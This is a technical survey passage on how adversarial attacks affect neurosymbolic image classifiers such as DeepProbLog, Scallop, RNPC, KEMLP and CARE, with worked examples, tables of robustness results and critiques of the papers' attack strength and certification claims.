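### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard example is a system that adds two handwritten digits. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a logic programming language for such systems. A network takes one image at a time and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. The program contains one rule, which defines the total as the sum of the two digits.

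Suppose that for the left image the network gives 0.7 to "3" and 0.3 to "5", and for the right image 0.8 to "5" and 0.2 to "3". Four combinations are possible:

| Left and right digit | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 8 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 8 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 10 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 6 |

DeepProbLog adds the probabilities of all combinations that yield the same total, so 8 has a probability of 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

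The training data label each pair of images only with the sum of its two digits. To train the network, DeepProbLog turns the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications, computes derivatives along with the probabilities, and uses them to update the network's weights as usual. In the example, the derivative of the probability of 8 with respect to the probability that the left image is a 3 is 0.8, because the predicted probability that the right image is a 5 is 0.8. An attacker can backpropagate the same derivatives to the pixels, so PGD works on the whole system without a smooth substitute for the rule.

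Manhaeve and colleagues compare this design with an ordinary network that sorts each pair of images into one of 19 totals. That network has to learn addition from examples, while the hybrid only has to learn to read digits. The hybrid can also add multi-digit numbers without more training.

Exact summation becomes slow as the number of images grows, because two digits have 100 combinations and five have 100,000. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a language that can limit this work by keeping only the k most probable proofs of each answer. With k = 1, Scallop would keep only "3 and 5" for the total of 8 and give that total a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.62. According to Li and colleagues, one proof is the default and works best for many applications.

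These hybrids can learn from very little data. In a simplified Pac-Man game, a Scallop program planned the moves while a network only identified what was in each cell. In tests without an attacker, the hybrid won 99.4% of games after 50 training games, while a network that learned the whole task won 84.9% after 50,000.

### Why a correct rule does not repair a wrong attribute

If an attacker makes the network read the 3 in 3 + 5 as an 8, the program computes 8 + 5 = 13. The program adds correctly but gets the wrong answer, and it can't detect the error because 8 and 5 are both valid digits. Misreading just one digit always changes the sum, so the attacker can choose whichever image is easier to perturb.

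Other rules still give the correct result despite some prediction errors. If the task is to count how many images show a 3 or a 4, misreading a 7 as a 1 doesn't change the count. An error changes the count only when it moves a digit into or out of the group of 3s and 4s.

In Teso's example described earlier, where two digits had to add up to 5, a correct rule even spread one error to the second digit. Teso concludes that every network that feeds the rules needs protection, and so does the model as a whole, because an attacker may still fool a robust network by luck. Access to the rules could also help an attacker find the smallest change that produces a chosen output. For example, to raise the sum of 3 and 5 from 8 to 9, the attacker can change the 3 into a 4 or the 5 into a 6, whichever is easier.

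A theorem from 2025 limits how much damage can pass from the attributes to the class. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a hybrid called a neural probabilistic circuit (NPC). Networks predict the attributes, and a probabilistic circuit, learned from data, gives the probability of each class for each combination of attributes. The class score is a sum over all combinations:

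P(class y | image) = Σ P(combination | image) · P(class y | combination)

This has the same form as the digit sum, except that the circuit can give intermediate probabilities where the addition rule gives only 0 or 1.

The theorem measures changes by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If an attack moves "red" from 0.9 to 0.7 and "not red" from 0.1 to 0.3, the distance is 0.2. With d for the distance between the predictions on the clean and the perturbed image, the theorem states that

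d(class) ≤ d(all attributes jointly) ≤ Σ d(each attribute)

For distances of 0.2 for colour and 0.1 for shape, the class probabilities can shift by at most 0.3. The published version of this bound averages the worst case over all inputs and assumes that the attributes are independent given the image.

Chen and Zhao conclude that the circuit does not reduce robustness, and that robustness depends only on the attribute networks. The proof shows that the circuit cannot enlarge the shift, but it does not show that the circuit corrects it. If an attack flips one attribute completely, that attribute's distance is 1, and the bound allows any change of class.

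The bound also doesn't cover systems that discard forbidden combinations and rescale the rest, as in Teso's example. Suppose the digits must add up to 5, and the network gives the left image 0.98 for "1" and 0.02 for "2", and the right image 0.98 for "3" and 0.02 for "4". The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) both have a weight of 0.0196, so each has a probability of 0.5 after rescaling. If an attack moves the left image to 0.90 and 0.10, the weights become 0.018 and 0.098, and the probability of (2, 3) rises to about 0.84. A shift of 0.08 in one attribute changes the output by 0.34 because the most likely digits, 1 and 3, don't add up to 5, and rescaling magnifies the small weights of the pairs that do.

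The rules also affect whether an attacker can force a particular output. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* tested DeepProbLog models that multiply a pictured digit by a known one. A backdoor aimed at 13, which is not a product of two digits, never succeeded, while one aimed at 0 succeeded in up to 99.9% of cases. On most tasks, the rules gave little protection against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer.

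### Scallop models against plain networks

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran the broadest test of this design. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, they attacked Scallop models and plain networks on six tasks. For each task, both kinds of model had the same backbone, but the plain network ended in learned layers that output the answer, while the Scallop model ended in a Scallop program.

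The attacks were white-box, included the symbolic part, and used the L∞ norm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the budget was 0.03 (slightly less than 8/255) for most image tasks and 0.001 for speech. For leaves it was 0.007, because both kinds of model failed completely at 0.03. Richards and colleagues report the attack success rate as the relative drop in accuracy. The table adds the remaining accuracy, computed from their figures. All values are percentages, and ranges cover hybrids with different values of k.

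| Task | Clean: plain | Clean: hybrid | Relative drop: plain | Relative drop: hybrid | Remaining: plain | Remaining: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 3s and 4s in five images | 97.5 | 98.1–98.5 | 31.4 | 7.1–9.0 | 66.9 | 89.3–91.5 |
| Adding three digits | 97.5 | 97.8 | 18.1 | 6.6–6.7 | 79.9 | 91.2–91.3 |
| Adding five digits | 28.3 | 96.3–96.8 | 99.1 | 10.4–11.3 | 0.3 | 85.9–86.3 |
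| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 70.8–71.5 | 97.2 | 94.3–97.3 | 2.2 | 1.9–4.1 |
| Leaves | 86.3 | 80.9–85.0 | 60.0 | 67.9–78.6 | 34.5 | 18.2–26.0 |
| Pathfinder | 72.6 | 72.7–73.4 | 71.3 | 97.1–99.0 | 20.8 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Speech | 86.2 | 84.8–87.7 | 66.4 | 81.0–86.9 | 29.0 | 11.1–16.2 |

The hybrids did better on arithmetic and worse on leaves, Pathfinder and speech. On CIFAR-10 both kinds failed.

Adding five digits is a poor comparison because the plain network never learned the task. Of the 100,000 possible combinations, only one gives a total of 0, while 6,000 give a total of 22, so the training data contains very few examples of extreme totals. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test because clean accuracy was nearly equal, and the plain network still lost far more accuracy under attack. The gap also appeared with a quarter of the training data and three images, where both kinds of model had 97.8% clean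 accuracy but the relative drop under attack was 12.0% for the plain network and 7.5% for the hybrid.

On the addition task, the hybrid's program seems to pass on the digit reader's errors without adding or removing any. With two images and k = 3, the hybrid's relative drop was 4.5%, as expected if the attack misled the network on each digit about 2.3% of the time. At that rate, the drop would be 6.7% for three images and 10.9% for five, close to the measured 6.6–6.7% and 10.4–11.3%. The plain network's drop rose faster, from 8.0% with two images to 18.1% with three, so its learned replacement for addition was probably another weak point.

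The study's L∞ budget of 0.03 is a tenth of the usual 0.3 for MNIST, which limits what these results can show. A digit reader with ordinary training that misreads 2.3% of digits at 0.03 would probably misread most digits at 0.3, and no rule for addition could then recover the total. The study also includes no adversarially trained network, so it doesn't show whether the hybrid would keep its advantage against one.

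**CIFAR-10.** The hybrid predicted 11 attributes, such as "has wheels" and "is mammal", and a table of classes and attributes determined the label. Under attack, the plain network kept 2.2% accuracy, and three of the four hybrids kept between 2.5% and 4.1%. These figures contradict the statement by Richards and colleagues that the plain network kept more accuracy. The differences hardly matter, because stronger attacks usually reduce undefended CIFAR-10 networks to zero.

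Many pairs of classes in the attribute table differ in only one attribute, so an attacker can change the class by changing that attribute. A cat differs from a dog only in "has retractable claws", a deer from a horse only in "has antlers", and a car from a ship only in "has wheels". Some attributes are also invisible in many photographs, as Richards and colleagues note for aeroplanes with their wheels retracted. In those photographs, a network can predict "has wheels" only by recognising the aeroplane from other features.

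In the leaf task, the hybrid predicted shape, margin and texture, and derived one of 11 species from them. Although these attributes are visible, the hybrid retained 8 to 16 percentage points less accuracy under attack than the plain network. The dataset has only 40 images per class, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but all three hybrids did worse than the plain network. In the speech task, the hybrid predicted up to six phonemes and derived one of 13 words from them. It lost more accuracy under attack than the plain network for all four values of k. The hybrid and plain speech models also used different loss functions, so the rules may not be the only cause.

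The number of proofs made little difference to robustness. Richards and colleagues trained models with larger values of k and then ran them with only the most probable proof. The attack success rate changed by 0.4 percentage points or less on every task they tried.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In Pathfinder, a classifier must decide whether a path connects two dots in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The hybrid predicted a dot score for each of the 1,024 pixels and a link score for each of 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels. Its program answered "connected" if it found a chain of links between two dots. The hybrid was as accurate as the plain network on unperturbed images, so the usual test gave no sign of a fault.

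Richards and colleagues then plotted the predicted dots and links over the images and found that they were unrelated to the real ones. For every image, the network drew the same small circuit in the same place and switched a single dot on or off to give the answer. The program's logic was valid, but the network had used the program as a roundabout way to output a yes or a no.

Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a wrong mapping from inputs to attributes that still gives the right label for every input. In its example, two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right. In 20 training runs, all the models learned to predict the labels, but 11 did so with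 the digits swapped.

Training on the label alone does not favour the true reading over the other. Ideally, a model would express this uncertainty by giving a 0 followed by a 1 a probability of 0.5 for (0, 1) and 0.5 for (1, 0). DeepProbLog and Scallop normally treat the attributes as independent, and an independent model cannot express this. If each digit has a probability of 0.5, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) also receive 0.25 each, so the correct label gets a probability of only 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards full confidence in one reading, which may be the wrong one. Van Krieken and colleagues cite earlier work by Marconato and colleagues showing that the most reliable remedy is to label the attributes themselves, which is expensive.

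Some rules make shortcuts impossible. In digit addition with one shared reader, two images of the same digit d sum to 2d, so the reader gets such pairs right only if it reads each image as d. This may be one reason the addition hybrids behaved well.

The main argument for deriving labels from attributes fails when an attribute predictor learns a shortcut. To change an "octagonal" prediction, an attacker should have to make the network detect a different shape, but if the prediction depends on some faint texture that happens to separate the training classes, altering the texture is enough. On Pathfinder, one switched dot determined the answer, and ten PGD steps defeated the hybrid almost completely.

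Richards and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are associated with adversarial vulnerability, but their evidence comes from one task, with no hybrid that had learned the correct dots and links for comparison. The counting task is a reason for caution, because it also allows shortcuts (a network that called every 3 a 4 would get all the counts right), yet its hybrids were more robust than the plain network. Such shortcuts may be harmless because the network still has to recognise the shapes. A tester can find out which kind of shortcut a hybrid has learned by measuring attribute accuracy on a small labelled sample, or by plotting the attributes as Richards and colleagues did.

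### Concept bottleneck models

Much research on predicted attributes uses learned predictors instead of hand-written rules. A concept bottleneck model, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, predicts attributes with a network and feeds them to a simple predictor, often a linear layer, that outputs the class. People can see which attributes led to a decision. These models normally learn from attribute labels, which makes shortcuts less likely than in Scallop models trained on final answers.

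Earlier findings on the robustness of concept bottleneck models seem to conflict, but they can both hold because the attacks had different targets. According to Chen and Zhao's summary, Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found these models more robust than ordinary networks to attacks on the class. Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that attacks on the attributes often made the models give the wrong class, and proposed a form of adversarial training that keeps the attributes stable. A gain in robustness from using attributes does not prove that rules help. Richards and colleagues cite a study by Sitawarin and colleagues in which a model with an intermediate symbolic representation was more robust even though a second network, not a set of rules, produced the label.

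The linear layer may be a weakness because a large weight on one attribute can turn a small shift in that attribute's score into a large shift in the class score. The theorem on NPCs doesn't apply to such a layer.

### Attribute combinations as an error-correcting code

Chen and Zhao propose the robust neural probabilistic circuit (RNPC) as a way to recover the right class even when some attributes are wrong. RNPC treats each class's attribute combination like a word in an error-correcting code. Engineers use such codes to send data over noisy lines, choosing code words that differ in enough places that a word with one or two errors is still closer to the original than to any other code word.

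A no-entry sign might be red, circular and marked with a slash. If an attack changes the colour, the network predicts "blue, circular, slash", a combination that no class has. An NPC uses the circuit's prediction for this combination, which may be poor because the training data contain hardly any such signs. RNPC instead counts the combination as evidence for no-entry, the class whose attributes are closest to it.

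The number of attributes in which two combinations differ is their Hamming distance. If d is the smallest distance between combinations of different classes, RNPC can correct errors up to the radius

r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For d = 3 the radius is 1, and for d = 5 it is 2. Each class has a neighbourhood, which contains its own combinations and all unused ones within r changes of them. RNPC computes the class score as follows and then rescales the scores to add up to 1:

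score(y) = Σ P(attributes in the neighbourhood of c | image) · Σ P(y | a)

The outer sum covers every class c, and the inner sum covers the combinations a that belong to c.

Take two classes with three attributes each, coded 000 and 222. The distance is 3, so the radius is 1, and any reading with at least two zeros falls in the neighbourhood of 000. Suppose an image belongs to class 000 and the network gives each attribute a probability of 0.95 for 0 and 0.05 for 2. The neighbourhood of 000 then has a weight of

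0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

Now an attack flips the first attribute, so that 0 has a probability of 0.05 and 2 has 0.95. The weight of 000 is the sum of four cases:

| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0451 |
| 200 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.8574 |
| 020 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024 |
| 002 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0024 |

The right class wins easily, with a total of 0.907. If the attack flips two attributes, the most probable reading is 220, which is in the neighbourhood of 222. The correction that protects the class against one error then gives 0.907 to the wrong class and only 0.093 to the right one, so the system is confident in the wrong answer.

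### Tests of RNPC

NPC and RNPC share trained networks and a circuit, and differ only in how they combine the outputs. Comparing them isolates the effect of the code, which few studies of hybrids do. Chen and Zhao also tested a standard concept bottleneck model and the Deep Concept Reasoner, which learns logical rules over attributes.

The clearest gain came on MNIST-Add5, a dataset in which each image shows five digits and the class is their total. All four models had over 99% clean accuracy. Chen and Zhao ran 50-step PGD attacks on one digit at a time. NPC's accuracy fell below 40% at an L∞ budget of 0.11 and below 60% at an L2 budget of 11, while RNPC's stayed above 80% in both cases. When the attack targeted two digits, RNPC's accuracy was still 37% higher than that of the best other model. As the theory predicts, the advantage shrank when the attack targeted more digits than the radius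 of 2 allows for.

Chen and Zhao also varied the radius. Accuracy under attack was highest at a radius of 2 and lower at smaller and larger radii. At a radius of 5, every neighbourhood covers all possible combinations, so the image has no influence on the answer. Accuracy was then 29.9% with or without the attack. Three of the ten digit strings in the dataset add up to 26, so always answering 26 would be right about 30% of the time.

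These ten strings are the main reason for caution, because any two of them differ in all five places. Chen and Zhao built the dataset from this fixed list, which includes 63746 and 09531, so one correctly read digit identifies the string and therefore the total. Ordinary addition lacks this redundancy. For example, 63746 and 63747 have different totals but differ in only one place, so the distance is 1, the radius is 0, and RNPC cannot correct any errors.

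The same problem appears with real attributes. The full GTSRB traffic-sign dataset has a distance of 1, as does the CIFAR-10 table used by Richards and colleagues. To obtain a distance of 3, Chen and Zhao left out many signs and merged the rest into four broad classes, such as speed limits and warnings. The resulting system cannot tell a limit of 30 from a limit of 80, so it would be of little use in a car.

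RNPC was no more robust than NPC even on this easier version. Both beat the other two models at small budgets, but the lead disappeared as the budget grew. Attacking one attribute also lowered the accuracy of the others, an effect that Chen and Zhao call attack propagation. In their data, every diamond-shaped sign is white, so a network may use the diamond shape to recognise "white". An attack on shape would then change the predicted colour too, and two errors exceed the radius of 1. The digits in MNIST-Add5 occupy separate parts of the image, so it is easier to disturb one without the others. The code also added nothing on a dataset of synthetic faces with eight attributes, where NPC and RNPC were about equally robust.

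Adversarial training reduced the propagation. Chen and Zhao trained the attribute networks on images perturbed to change one randomly chosen attribute, and both NPC and RNPC then beat the other models at every perturbation budget. They describe this training only for NPC and RNPC, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other models would still do worse if trained the same way.

The attacks were weaker than they could have been, because each one maximised the error on chosen attributes, not on the final class. To change RNPC's total for 63746, an attacker does best to move three digits towards another string on the list, such as 09531. This gives 09546, which differs from 09531 in only two digits. An attack that only makes three digits wrong may produce a string that is not close to any on the list. RNPC's score consists of sums and products, so a tester could run PGD directly on the final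 class. The accuracy of over 80% might well fall under such an attack. The code-based defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke is a further reason to run this test.

RNPC and NPC kept accuracy close to 100% under the Carlini-Wagner attack on several datasets, but Chen and Zhao ran the attack for only 10 optimisation steps per search round, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 in their own comparisons. Chen and Zhao report no AutoAttack results. They also include no plain network, so their experiments compare hybrids only with one another, not with the classifiers they would replace.

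A theorem in the same paper seems to favour RNPC by an enormous margin. It requires attribute networks with random noise, such that no perturbation within the budget changes an output probability by more than a factor of e^ε (here ε is a privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget). For K attributes, the theorem limits the change in RNPC's class probabilities to

α = e^(Kε) − 1

and the limit for NPC is α multiplied by half the number of attribute combinations. For five digits, that makes it 50,000 times as large. But both values are upper limits, and a higher limit doesn't prove that the actual change is larger. Total variation distance can never exceed 1 in any case. With five attributes and ε = 0.5, the value Chen and Zhao chose for their noise experiment, α is about 11.2, so neither limit rules anything out. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem: with noise added, RNPC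 still beat NPC clearly on both digit datasets, although the noise lowered the accuracy of both.

To use RNPC on ordinary data, a designer would have to increase the distance between classes. Chen and Zhao suggest repeating some attributes or adding new ones. Repeating an attribute increases the nominal distance, but if both copies come from the same network, one perturbation flips both. New attributes require new labels for every training image, and they help only if an attack on one attribute leaves the others intact. Separate detectors have to meet the same condition.

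## Cross-checking separate detectors with rules

A hybrid can also run several models on the same image and combine their outputs with weighted rules. This makes the classifier harder to fool only if a single perturbation rarely fools several models at once. The main systems of this kind date from 2020 to 2024, and the networks they outperformed are no longer the strongest available.

### How KEMLP combines the outputs

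KEMLP, the 2021 road-sign classifier by Gürel and colleagues, combines a main network that classifies the whole sign with weaker detectors for the sign's border and contents. A rule links each detector to a label. A permissive rule gives a sufficient condition for the label ("an octagonal sign is a stop sign"), and a preventative rule gives a necessary one ("a stop sign is octagonal"). The rules form a factor graph, in which each rule adds its weight to the score of every answer that satisfies it.

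For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", the probability of an answer o is

P(o) = exp(b_o + w · T(o = s) + Σ wᵢ · T(sᵢ ⇒ o) + Σ wⱼ · T(o ⇒ sⱼ)) / Z

Here s is the main network's output, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the outputs of the permissive and preventative detectors. All of them are 0 or 1. T is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. An implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. The term b_o is a bias, and Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1.

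Suppose an attacker perturbs a speed limit sign so that the main network, with weight 2, answers "stop". An octagon detector with a preventative rule of weight 3 finds no octagon. With no bias, the sums are as follows:

| Answer | Main network | Octagon rule | Sum | exp(sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7.39 |
| Not stop | 0 | 3 | 3 | 20.09 |

The probability of "stop" is 7.39/27.48, or 0.27, so the rule corrects the error. If the attacker also fools the octagon detector, the sums are 5 and 3, and the probability of "stop" rises to 0.88. Finding an octagon satisfies the preventative rule whichever answer is right, so the main network alone would also give 0.88. Such a rule can lower the probability of "stop" but cannot raise it.

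A permissive rule is needed for the opposite error, when the main network misses a real stop sign. If a permissive octagon rule with weight 3 is added, detecting an octagon gives "stop" a probability of 0.73 even though the main network disagrees. But an attacker can exploit this by fooling only the octagon detector, which has the largest weight and is now the easiest target. If the detector reports an octagon on a speed limit sign that the main network reads correctly, the outputs are the same as before and "stop" again gets 0.73.

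Gürel and colleagues learn the weights from training data. The main network is almost perfect on clean images, so ordinary training would give it nearly all the weight. They therefore flip its output at random in a chosen share of the training examples, which makes the system rely more on the detectors. They don't corrupt the detectors' outputs in these examples, so the learned weights suit attacks that target only the main network.

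### The independence assumption

The theorem behind KEMLP gives a lower bound on its accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images. In the simplest case, the main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are n permissive and n preventative detectors of equal quality. A permissive octagon detector finds an octagon on a share a of stop signs and, wrongly, on a share f of other signs. The bound is then

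accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(a − f)²)

With a = 0.8 and f = 0.3, two detectors of each type guarantee 63%, and ten of each guarantee 99.3%. Enough mediocre detectors could therefore make up for a main network that fails on every attacked image.

The proof assumes that, for a given true label, the models err independently on both clean and attacked images. Suppose five detectors decide by majority vote, and an attack fools each of them on 20% of images. If their errors are independent, three or more detectors are wrong on 5.8% of images, but if the same images fool all five, the vote fails on 20%, as often as a single detector.

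An attacker who optimises one perturbation against all the detectors makes joint errors more common and raises each detector's own error rates. The values of a and f for attacked images should therefore be measured under an attack on the detectors themselves. The bound gives no guarantee once f equals a.

The norm also affects how hard it is to attack both kinds of detector at once. KEMLP's border detectors use only the pixels of the border, and its content detectors use only those inside. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by the full 8/255, so perturbing the border doesn't weaken the attack on the contents. An L2 budget is shared between the two regions, and an equal split leaves each with 71% of the total.

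### KEMLP's road-sign experiments

Gürel and colleagues used 12 of the 43 GTSRB classes, with 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images. Their system contains 19 models: the main network, 17 yes-or-no detectors and a digit reader. GrabCut, an image-segmentation algorithm that uses no neural network, first separates the sign from the background. The border detectors then receive only the border pixels, and the content detectors only the symbol's outlines.

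The L∞ attacks came in three settings:

- a white-box attack on the main network, with 1,000 PGD steps;
- a black-box attack on the main network, using perturbations made on a separately trained copy;
- a black-box attack on the whole pipeline, using perturbations made on a single network trained to imitate it.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the main network alone and of KEMLP built around it. The attacks use a budget of 8/255, and the adversarially trained networks differ in the budget used during training.

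| Main network | Clean: alone | Clean: KEMLP | White-box, main: alone | White-box, main: KEMLP | Black-box, pipeline: alone | Black-box, pipeline: KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4 | 98.3 | 43.1 | 71.8 | 60.5 | 76.2 |
| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 93.7 | 96.8 | 71.8 | 81.6 | 87.1 | 89.4 |
| Adversarially trained, 16/255 | 84.5 | 94.7 | 71.9 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 86.4 |

With an ordinary main network, KEMLP scored 71.8%, the same as an adversarially trained network without rules. However, the comparison is biased towards KEMLP because the white-box attack targeted the whole adversarially trained network but only one of KEMLP's 19 models. KEMLP's clearest benefit was recovering most of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training at 16/255.

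The gains were smaller in the black-box tests. For the network trained at 8/255, KEMLP added 2.3 points under the pipeline attack, compared with 9.8 under the white-box attack on the main network. At a budget of 32/255, it reduced the accuracy of the network trained at 16/255 from 70.1% to 68.4%.

KEMLP raised the ordinary network's accuracy on stop signs with stickers from 5% to 87.5%, and that of a network trained to withstand small patches from 90% to 100%. This test used only 40 images. The stickers were taken from earlier work, added digitally, and not optimised against KEMLP's detectors. KEMLP also raised the ordinary network's accuracy under natural corruptions, from 57.6% to 72.4% for altered contrast but only from 76.2% to 78.1% for fog.

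Gürel and colleagues tried eleven values for the share of training outputs to flip and picked a suitable one for each group of tests, such as 0.8 for the white-box L∞ attacks and 0.2 for the black-box ones. An operator could not choose the share after seeing the attack, so these results are somewhat optimistic. Gürel and colleagues still report a consistent advantage across 46 attacks and corruptions when the share is fixed at 0.5.

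They did not run a white-box attack on the whole pipeline, because parts of it have no gradients. An adaptive attacker could get around this by keeping GrabCut's mask fixed while computing gradients. In the speed limit example with only the preventative rule, the attacker would try to increase

2 · (2p − 1) − 3 · (1 − q)

where p is the main network's score for "stop" and q is the octagon detector's score. This is a smooth version of the log-odds of "stop", so it takes account of both models and their weights.

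Gürel and colleagues cite the similar pattern in the black-box tests as evidence that KEMLP's robustness does not come only from gradient masking. This evidence is weak because one small network may imitate a pipeline of 19 models poorly, and a test with a poor surrogate can greatly overstate robustness. The baselines also lacked the segmentation step and the extra networks, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the rules.

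### Attacking the detectors as well

A later system, *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), provides a test closer to the missing one. It combines a main network with many detectors, all trained on noisy images. One of its datasets, Word50, contains pictures of 50 five-letter words. The main network reads the whole word, and five other networks each read one letter. Any three letters are enough to identify the word.

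Zhang and colleagues first attacked only the word network, then all six networks together. The table shows CARE's accuracy at the lowest noise level. For the joint attack, it shows the best of three versions.

| Perturbation size | Attack on word network only | Attack on all six networks |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.4 | 86.4% | 85.4% |
| L2, 0.8 | 82.4% | 69.2% |
| L2, 1.2 | 80.4% | 52.6% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.0% | 78.6% |
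| L∞, 8/255 | 81.2% | 44.2% |

For the largest perturbations, testing only the word network would have overstated CARE's robustness by 28 to 37 points. CARE was still far more robust than the models without letter detectors. The best of those models kept 3.8% accuracy when attacked directly with perturbations of L2 size 1.2.

A better joint attack might narrow this lead. Zhang and colleagues maximised the average loss of the word and letter networks, which pushes each letter towards any wrong letter. The resulting letters will seldom spell another word on the list, so the rules can often recover the correct word. An attacker who knows the rules would choose a target word and push all six networks towards it.

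An experiment with animal photographs tests the independence assumption more directly. The dataset, AwA2, covers 50 species and 85 attributes such as "furry" and "has flippers". At the lowest noise level, the attack targeted only the main network, yet CARE's accuracy fell to 80.6% at an L∞ size of 2/255, 32.6% at 4/255 and 3.4% at 8/255. With working attribute detectors, the rules should have corrected many of these errors, so the perturbations must also have misled the detectors. Training with four times as much noise raised accuracy at 8/255 to only 37.2%.

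Zhang and colleagues found that attacks with an L2 size of 3.0 on one AwA2 detector affected only a few of the others. But on their images of 224 by 224 pixels, an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 12.2, and the detectors may fail together under these larger perturbations. In 2025, Chen and Zhao similarly found that attacking one attribute of road signs reduced the accuracy of others.

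### Passing a certificate through the rules

A certificate avoids the independence assumption by covering every perturbation within the budget, including those that target all the detectors. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows how to obtain one for a system whose rules form a Markov logic network. Such a network gives every combination of true and false statements a score that grows with the weights of the rules the combination satisfies. The probability of a label is the total score of the combinations that include the label, divided by the total for all combinations.

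The certificate has three steps:

1. Smooth each detector by averaging its output over noisy copies of the image. If the average is g, a perturbation of L2 size d can move it only between Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − d/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + d/σ).
2. Find a lower bound on the probability of the correct label for any combination of detector outputs within those ranges.
3. Certify the image if this bound is above 0.5.

Take the rule "a stop sign is octagonal" with weight 3, a noise level σ of 0.25 and an L2 budget of 0.25. With p for the "stop" output and q for the octagon output, the Markov logic network gives

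P(stop) = p(q·e³ + 1 − q) / (p(q·e³ + 1 − q) + (1 − p)·e³)

Suppose the image is a speed limit sign, and the smoothed outputs are 0.2 for "stop" and 0.1 for "octagon". An attacker might raise them to 0.56 and 0.39. The "stop" network alone cannot certify "not stop", because 0.56 is above 0.5. With the rule, the probability of "stop" is at most 0.35, which certifies "not stop". The calculation assumes both outputs reach their worst values at once, so it holds even if the detectors' errors are perfectly correlated. It may be too pessimistic, since there may be no single perturbation that produces both values.

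The same rule, though true, can also remove a certificate if the "octagon" detector is too weak. Suppose a real stop sign has outputs of 0.9 for "stop" and 0.6 for "octagon". The attacker can lower the "stop" output only to 0.61, so the "stop" network is certified without the rule. But the attacker can lower the "octagon" output to 0.23, and with the rule, the probability of "stop" can then drop to 0.30.

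Yang and colleagues prove that the second step is computationally hard in general. With 25 yes-or-no detectors, there are about 33 million combinations. Their method bounds the two totals in the probability separately and links them with adjustable multipliers. For the multipliers they use, the extreme values lie at the ends of the detectors' ranges, so the program only has to check those ends. Any such multipliers give a valid bound, and a longer search over multipliers can only tighten it. Certifying an image took 5.39 seconds with 25 detectors.

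The method was tested on the 12 road signs from KEMLP. The table shows certified accuracy at each L2 radius, using the best noise level for that radius.

| Model | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed network without rules | 90.8% | 88.4% | 73.2% | 61.7% |
| Detectors and rules | 96.0% | 91.0% | 75.5% | 62.5% |

The gain shrinks from 5.2 points at the smallest radius to 0.8 at the largest. The comparison does not include a network trained on the same attributes without rules, so the gain may come partly from the extra detectors.

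The published certified accuracy of 24.2% for the system with rules, at σ = 0.12 and a radius of 1.00, is hard to explain. Even a smoothed output of 0.9999, about the highest that 100,000 noisy copies can establish, could fall to 0.000002 at that radius. The ranges would then include almost every possible set of outputs, including those typical of other signs, so hardly any image should be certifiable.

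In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues extracted prices and price changes from 4,810 news articles about nine companies, with rules requiring a reported price change to match the prices on consecutive days. They had no good way to certify the text models, so they assumed that an attacker could shift each model's output by a fixed amount. Adding the rules raised certified accuracy from 94.7% to 100% for a shift of 0.5, and from 38.4% to 58.8% for a shift of 0.9. The certification covers the reasoning step but not the system's resistance to changes in the text.

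### Larger rule sets: CARE and COLEP

CARE approximates the Markov logic network's exact calculation with a graph network, a neural network that passes information along the links between related statements. The approximation is fast enough that Zhang and colleagues could use 1,590 rules on AwA2, with detectors for the 85 attributes and 28 broader groups of animals. They apply randomized smoothing to the whole system, so the certificate covers joint attacks without needing a separate range for each detector.

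The table shows certified accuracy at the radii that Zhang and colleagues highlight. The multi-task network also learns to predict the attributes but uses no rules. The PDF data have 3,514 yes-or-no features per file, and an L0 radius of 7 means the attacker may change any seven of them.

| Dataset | Radius | Best other baseline | Multi-task network | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | L2, 2.0 | 36.0% | 34.0% | 61.8% |
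| Word50, words | L2, 0.5 | 24.8% | 11.8% | 73.6% |
| GTSRB, 12 signs | L2, 0.4 | 83.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| PDF malware | L0, 7 | 22.6% | 53.8% | 54.5% |

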